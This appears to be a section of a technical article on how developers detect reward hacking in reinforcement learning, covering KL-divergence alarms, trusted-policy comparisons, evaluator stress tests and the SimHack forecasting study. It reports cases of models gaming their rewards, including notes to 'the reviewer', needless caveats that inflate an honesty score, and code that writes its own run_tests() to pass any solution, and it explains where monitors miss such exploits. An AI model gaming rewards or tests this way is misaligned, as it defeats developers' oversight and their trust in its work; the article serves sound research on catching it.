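| | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICT, mean | 0.784 | 0.833 | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.866 |
| CLIP, mean | 0.288 | 0.267 | 0.220 | 0.192 | 0.159 |
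| HPS, mean | 0.256 | 0.253 | 0.245 | 0.230 | 0.224 |
| HP, mean | 0.779 | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| ICT, KL | 6.0 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| CLIP, KL | 5.5 | 19.4 | 5.0 | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| HPS, KL | 9.2 | 20.0 | 5.3 | 13.1 | 19.6 |
| HP, KL | 4.8 | 14.2 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 11.3 |

The mean scores show no clear break at step 200. The HPS score fell slightly at every checkpoint, whereas in the textbook case the exploited score climbs. The CLIP score fell much faster, but the experts attributed the hacking to HPS. The standard deviations of the ICT, CLIP and HP scores shrank by 24% to 42%, but only between steps 200 and 300, after the hacking had begun.

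All four KL values jumped at step 200. Ba and colleagues accept the jump as a possible sign of the collapse but point out that it doesn't show which reward was at fault, because the four values rose together. HPS had the highest value, but it was only 0.6 above CLIP's.

This KL most likely compares the distribution of each reward's scores with an earlier distribution of the same scores. It is probably not the KL on a language-model dashboard, which compares the policy with its reference model. Ba and colleagues describe it only as the divergence "from a reference distribution". But a policy has a single divergence from its reference model at each step, however many reward models score the output, so the four different values must measure something else.

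Fifty pictures give a poor estimate of such a distribution. Between steps 100 and 200, the mean HP score changed by 0.0004, about a third of a standard deviation, while the KL for that score tripled. If the scores were normally distributed with a constant spread, the mean would have to shift by 2.2 standard deviations to produce that rise in KL. Much of the rise may therefore be noise.

The timing is also uncertain. The paper's table of KL over time gives four values for step 400. Another table, which compares several prompts at step 300, gives the same four values for the first prompt, so at least one label must be wrong. If the dip at step 300 is real, an alarm set at a KL of 10 would have gone off at step 200 and stopped at step 300, even though the hacking continued.

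The result about averages is the useful one for language models, and it agrees with the earlier arithmetic on partial faults. We can infer little from the KL result about a policy's KL curve. Ba and colleagues also used a different training method, passing gradients directly through the reward models instead of using sampled rewards. The jump appeared at the same checkpoint as the experts' first signs of hacking, so it gave no advance warning.

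Scores from reward models not used in training gave somewhat better warning. When Ba and colleagues trained on CLIP alone, the CLIP score had risen 3.4% by step 200, and the two human-preference scores, HPS and HP, had fallen by less than 0.1%. By step 300, CLIP was up 6.6%, HPS was down 2.6% and HP was down 1.0%.

Their solution uses a vision-language model to check the pictures every 100 steps against examples of each reward model's failures. In the run they describe, it flagged HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, and each time it removed that reward and returned to an earlier checkpoint. Each check takes about 12 seconds, which adds 2% to the training time. Because the examples come from earlier failures of the same reward models, it could miss a new kind of failure, and one run can't show how often it would interrupt sound training.

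### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

A KL curve shows how far the policy has moved from the model it started from, but a well-trained policy also moves away from that model. Pan and colleagues (2022) proposed a different comparison in Polynomaly, an early benchmark for detecting reward hacking. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the proposed detector uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare a suspect policy's distribution of actions with that of a trusted policy, and looks for sudden changes in which the proxy reward stays high while true performance collapses.

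Comparing the policy with a trusted one that has also learned to solve the task removes one weakness of the KL curve, because ordinary learning no longer counts as divergence. But the developer needs a trusted policy of about the same ability, and for frontier models there may not be one. If the trusted policy is weaker, a policy that is simply better at the task would also diverge from it.

A later method does not use the trusted policy. Deshpande and colleagues show a language model a group of transcripts, some honest and some possibly hacked, and ask it to find the odd ones out. According to Wang and colleagues, this exposes subtle exploits, such as changes to hidden global variables, that the same kind of judge consistently misses when it reads transcripts one at a time.

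### What supports a KL limit of 10?

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, an older guide, advises keeping the KL between 0 and 10. The lower limit is sound because the true KL is never negative. A negative estimate is also harmful because it turns the KL penalty into a bonus. The FAQ warns that earning this bonus can be much easier than learning the task.

One way to do it exploits a minimum response length. Suppose the generation code forbids the end marker until the response is long enough. The policy learns to put 90% of its probability on the forbidden marker, where the reference puts 10%, and otherwise keeps the reference's proportions. Every token that the code does allow is then nine times less probable under the policy than under the reference, so each contributes −2.2 nats. Over 20 tokens at a β of 0.05, the policy earns a bonus of 2.2 for nothing. (The FAQ has the policy give the end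 marker a very low probability, but that would push the estimate up.)

The upper limit is only a rule of thumb. The FAQ's suggested settings generate at most 32 tokens, so the same limit would be far stricter for a long chain of thought. Even with short responses, the KL divergence went well past 10 in one run in Hugging Face's reconstruction of OpenAI's 2019 code.

A warning limit can be useless if it is copied without its units. The sample code in *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025), a practitioner's guide to monitoring, prints a warning when the KL exceeds 0.5. It applies this limit to several metrics, including `objective/kl`, the divergence from the reference, and `policy/approxkl_avg`, the much smaller KL between successive policies. The warning would go off in many ordinary runs for the first metric and almost never for the second. If a log contains both, the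 code also adds them to one history and computes a single trend from the mixed values.

Limits set relative to a project's own baseline are easier to reuse. For example, von Csefalvay suggests measuring response lengths before reinforcement learning starts, then investigating any later change of more than 30% in the mean or 50% in the variance. These are also rules of thumb, without counts of how many failures they caught or how many healthy runs they flagged by mistake.

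### Setting limits from repeated sound runs

In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, the KL varied a lot between seeds, so even within one project a single good run is a poor guide to what is normal. An engineer can measure this variation by repeating a good run with several seeds and recording the highest KL each time.

If a new run is also sound, its peak is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With k earlier runs, the chance that it sets a new record is therefore 1/(k + 1), whatever the distribution of the peaks. A stricter limit needs an assumption about their distribution. If the logarithms of the peaks are roughly normal, with mean m and standard deviation s, a new sound run will exceed the following limit 2.5% of the time:

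log(limit) = m + t s √(1 + 1/k)

Here t is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty in s. The last column below gives t√(1 + 1/k).

| Sound runs | Chance that another sound run has a higher peak | Standard deviations above the mean for a 2.5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 17% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 9% | 2.4 |
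| 19 | 5% | 2.2 |

Suppose five sound runs peak at 6, 8, 9, 11 and 14 nats. An alarm at 14 nats would interrupt about one sound run in six. The formula sets the limit at 24 nats, which would miss a faulty run that stayed at 20. More runs would narrow the gap between the two limits, but few projects can carry out 19 full runs just to set an alarm.

Using one number per run avoids the extra false alarms that come from checking a curve at many steps. But the limit applies only to the training setup it came from, because a different β, learning rate, response length or reference policy can change the normal range. If every run in the set has the same unnoticed fault, the normal range will include the effects of that fault.

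### Do other curves move first?

Practitioners report that some curves change before a run visibly fails. Von Csefalvay's main example is response length, which often changes hundreds of steps before more obvious failures. Another is the clip fraction, the share of updates large enough to trigger PPO's clipping rule, which often grows before the KL explodes. Both patterns are plausible. For example, a policy can easily lengthen its answers, so if the reward model slightly prefers long ones, length will probably be one of the first things to change.

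Even if response length changed before past runs failed, it can be a poor guide during training, because it also changes in sound runs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are faulty, and an alarm catches 40 of them but also goes off in 20% of the sound ones. That gives 190 false alarms, so only 40 of its 230 warnings, or 17%, are real. The alarm may still be worth having if checking each warning takes a few minutes, but not if each warning stops an expensive run.

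Verma, whose runs used one or a few GPUs, gives a table of eight symptoms and what to check first for each. When reward climbs while test results fall, Verma suggests checking the separate reward components and auditing behaviour. When entropy collapses and then explodes, Verma suggests checking entropy, the spread of rewards and response length. KL from the reference policy isn't the first check for any of the eight symptoms.

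The accuracy of Verma's search agent fell about 300 steps before the run visibly broke down, so an engineer who waited for the breakdown would have noticed the decline too late. Curves may be more useful for catching sudden failures. In one of Verma's runs, entropy collapsed at step 30, and a plot of entropy would have shown it.

Some instabilities leave the standard averages unchanged until late. Microsoft (2026) described one in a January post on its developer blog, which occurred in long training runs for agents that use tools. Loss, reward, entropy and overall KL stayed stable while the importance weights developed longer and longer tails in the contexts that followed tool use. An importance weight is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it.

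The average importance weight hides such tails because its expected value is always 1. If 999 tokens in 1,000 have a weight of 0.9 and one has a weight of 100.9, the average is exactly 1, but the variance is about 10. A common guideline, which von Csefalvay repeats, is that the average weight should stay near 1, with a warning above 2 or below 0.5. This example would pass that test, but plotting the variance or the highest weights, separately for text that follows tool output, would reveal the outlier.

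### What caught a real case in February 2026?

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun leaving notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, and was exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the notes also appeared on tasks whose prompts did not.

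The company went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the training environments and resumed training. The company doesn't say what the reward and KL curves looked like, or whether a person or a program noticed the notes first. The honesty reward may well have looked like a success, since more caveats raised it and the developers wanted it to rise.

Notes to a reviewer are easy to count once someone has noticed them. On tasks that never mention a reviewer, the normal rate should be close to zero, so a few cases justify a closer look. But someone has to read the responses to notice the notes. If a habit appears in 1% of responses, a person who reads 300 has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 0.1%, the same chance requires reading about 3,000, a task better suited to a language model.

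Anthropic had a worse experience with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which tended to hack its rewards. The company didn't detect this until late in training. It then built monitoring tools, which grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training. The two cases suggest that examining outputs can help developers detect reward hacking sooner, although the comparison isn't controlled because the models and tasks also changed.

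The Hugging Face FAQ gives the same advice for more ordinary bugs. It describes faulty prompts, broken post-processing and responses cut off too soon as "very hard to see on the metrics but very obvious" in the generated text.

### Testing the evaluator during training

Shihab and colleagues also proposed looking for signals inside the scoring system, using evaluator stress tests that change the policy's responses in controlled ways and score them again. Some changes affect only the formatting, while others damage the meaning. A checkpoint is suspicious if the score responds strongly to formatting changes but weakly to damaged meaning.

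Neither the average reward nor the KL would reveal a change in which features of a response most affect its score. For example, early in a run, adding headings to a response might raise its score by 0.1, while replacing its key fact with a false one lowers it by 0.9. Later, adding headings might raise the score by 0.6, while the false fact lowers it by only 0.1. The reward model is the same, but the policy now writes responses whose scores depend more on formatting than on facts.

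Like the known-answer checks described earlier, the test can also detect a reversed reward sign, because damaging a response would then raise its score. But it depends on choosing the right changes. For example, a reward model that overvalues flattery would pass a test that varied only headings and facts.

A related study shows why detection that works in controlled tests may not work in practice. Shihab (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, ran automatic detectors for six kinds of reward hacking on 15,247 episodes from Atari games, simulated robots and custom tasks. Countermeasures reduced hacking by up to 54.6% in controlled scenarios. The trade-offs were harder to manage in practice because behaviour drifted, false positives caused problems and agents adapted to the countermeasures. The study covered five algorithms, but none of their environments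 resembled open-ended conversation, so the 54.6% figure can't be applied to a chatbot.

Other methods examine the reward model's internal representation of each response, the features from which it computes the score. Miao and colleagues found that responses from overoptimized policies fall outside the compact region that ordinary responses occupy. Their Cluster Separation Index flags extreme outliers. Beigi and colleagues train a second network on the same representation to separate genuinely good responses from exploits.

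Looking for outliers in the reward model's representation addresses a weakness of KL. A policy can move far from its reference and still write text that the reward model scores reliably, or move a little and write text that it scores unreliably. Distance in that representation is more closely related to whether the scores are reliable. But the reward model can also misjudge text that isn't an outlier. If human labelers often preferred flattering answers, new flattering answers will probably fall well inside the normal region.

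Another signal, which takes less compute to measure, comes from the policy. Miao and colleagues also found that, during reward hacking, the sum of absolute values in the policy's final layer drops sharply compared with the supervised model. They call this energy loss and interpret it as a sign that the policy's responses follow a high-scoring template regardless of the prompt. Measuring it requires no extra network, so a trainer can log it continuously.

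The survey by Wang and colleagues argues for these internal signals over KL, but reports no detection rates, false-alarm rates or lead times for them. It also warns that any signal used to stop training or adjust the loss comes under optimisation pressure, as an ensemble's disagreement does.

### Predicting hacking before the run starts

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to forecast the onset of hacking, which they defined as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses are hacks. In their test runs, they trained small Qwen3 models on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. In one version, they told the model in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would check its solution but didn't show it the function, so the model could write its own `run_tests()` that passed any solution.

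A correct program and a successful hack earned the same reward, 3.5 points, so a run that ended with only hacks could reach the same reward as one that ended with only correct programs. Deng and colleagues could tell such runs apart because they also ran the proper tests.

SimHack simulates behaviour instead of model weights. For each training problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else, and repeats two steps:

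1. It draws a batch of simulated responses from the current probabilities.
2. It updates the probabilities for every problem, using effects learned from earlier runs. Some effects strengthen or weaken existing tendencies, and others carry a behaviour from one problem to another.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to forecast runs of a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training recipes. They compared these forecasts with estimates from five real runs of each recipe, testing both against five further runs.

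| | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss in predicting early onsets (20th percentile) | 0.079 | 0.083 |

The second column shows how much runs of the same recipe vary. Even an estimate based on five complete runs missed the median onset of the next five by almost a quarter, which is another reason to distrust a limit based on one or two runs. SimHack's advantage nearly disappears in the last row, the one that matters most to a developer who wants to stop before hacking starts.

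These gains come from comparing SimHack with repeated real runs, not with reward or KL curves. SimHack also needs a working detector to label the runs it learns from, so it can forecast only known loopholes. Its practical use is in choosing a training recipe. Deng and colleagues used it to select four orderings of the training problems, which delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four baselines. One baseline deliberately put the problems most prone to hacking first, which may have inflated the difference.

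In these experiments, the hacking rate before training could also be a misleading guide to when the onset would come. A model that hacked more often at first sometimes took much longer to reach it than one that rarely hacked. The onset came earlier when training started with easy problems, and also when more responses were sampled per problem, which gives rare hacks more chances to appear and earn a reward.

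### Which pressures make a trait more common?

Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* on 3 December 2026, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework meant to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can address the cause of a misaligned trait.

The covariance formula used earlier to explain overoptimization gives a simple measurement of this kind. Let p be the share of responses with some trait, and let Δ be the average reward of responses with the trait minus the average reward of those without it. As the KL penalty weakens, with t = 1/β, the optimal policy's share changes at the rate

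dp/dt = p(1 − p) Δ

If the reward is a sum of components, Δ is the sum of the differences in each component, so an engineer can see which component rewards the trait. Suppose 1% of responses contain needless caveats, and these responses score 0.2 lower than the rest for helpfulness, 0.5 higher for honesty and 0.1 higher for style. The total difference is +0.4, so caveats should spread, mainly because of the honesty reward.

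An engineer could find this while the trait is still rare. If each component's scores have a standard deviation of 1, detecting the difference in honesty scores at three standard errors takes about 36 responses with caveats. If 1% of responses have caveats, that requires about 3,600 responses in all. At that rate, the habit would still add negligible KL, and the average reward would be rising as intended.

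The formula covers only what the reward directly favours, and it assumes an idealised policy. In a real network, training on one kind of prompt can change behaviour on another, as happened with OpenAI's goblins, and SimHack needed separate terms for such effects. The formula also requires a list of traits to measure, and before February 2026 that list might not have included notes to an imaginary reviewer.
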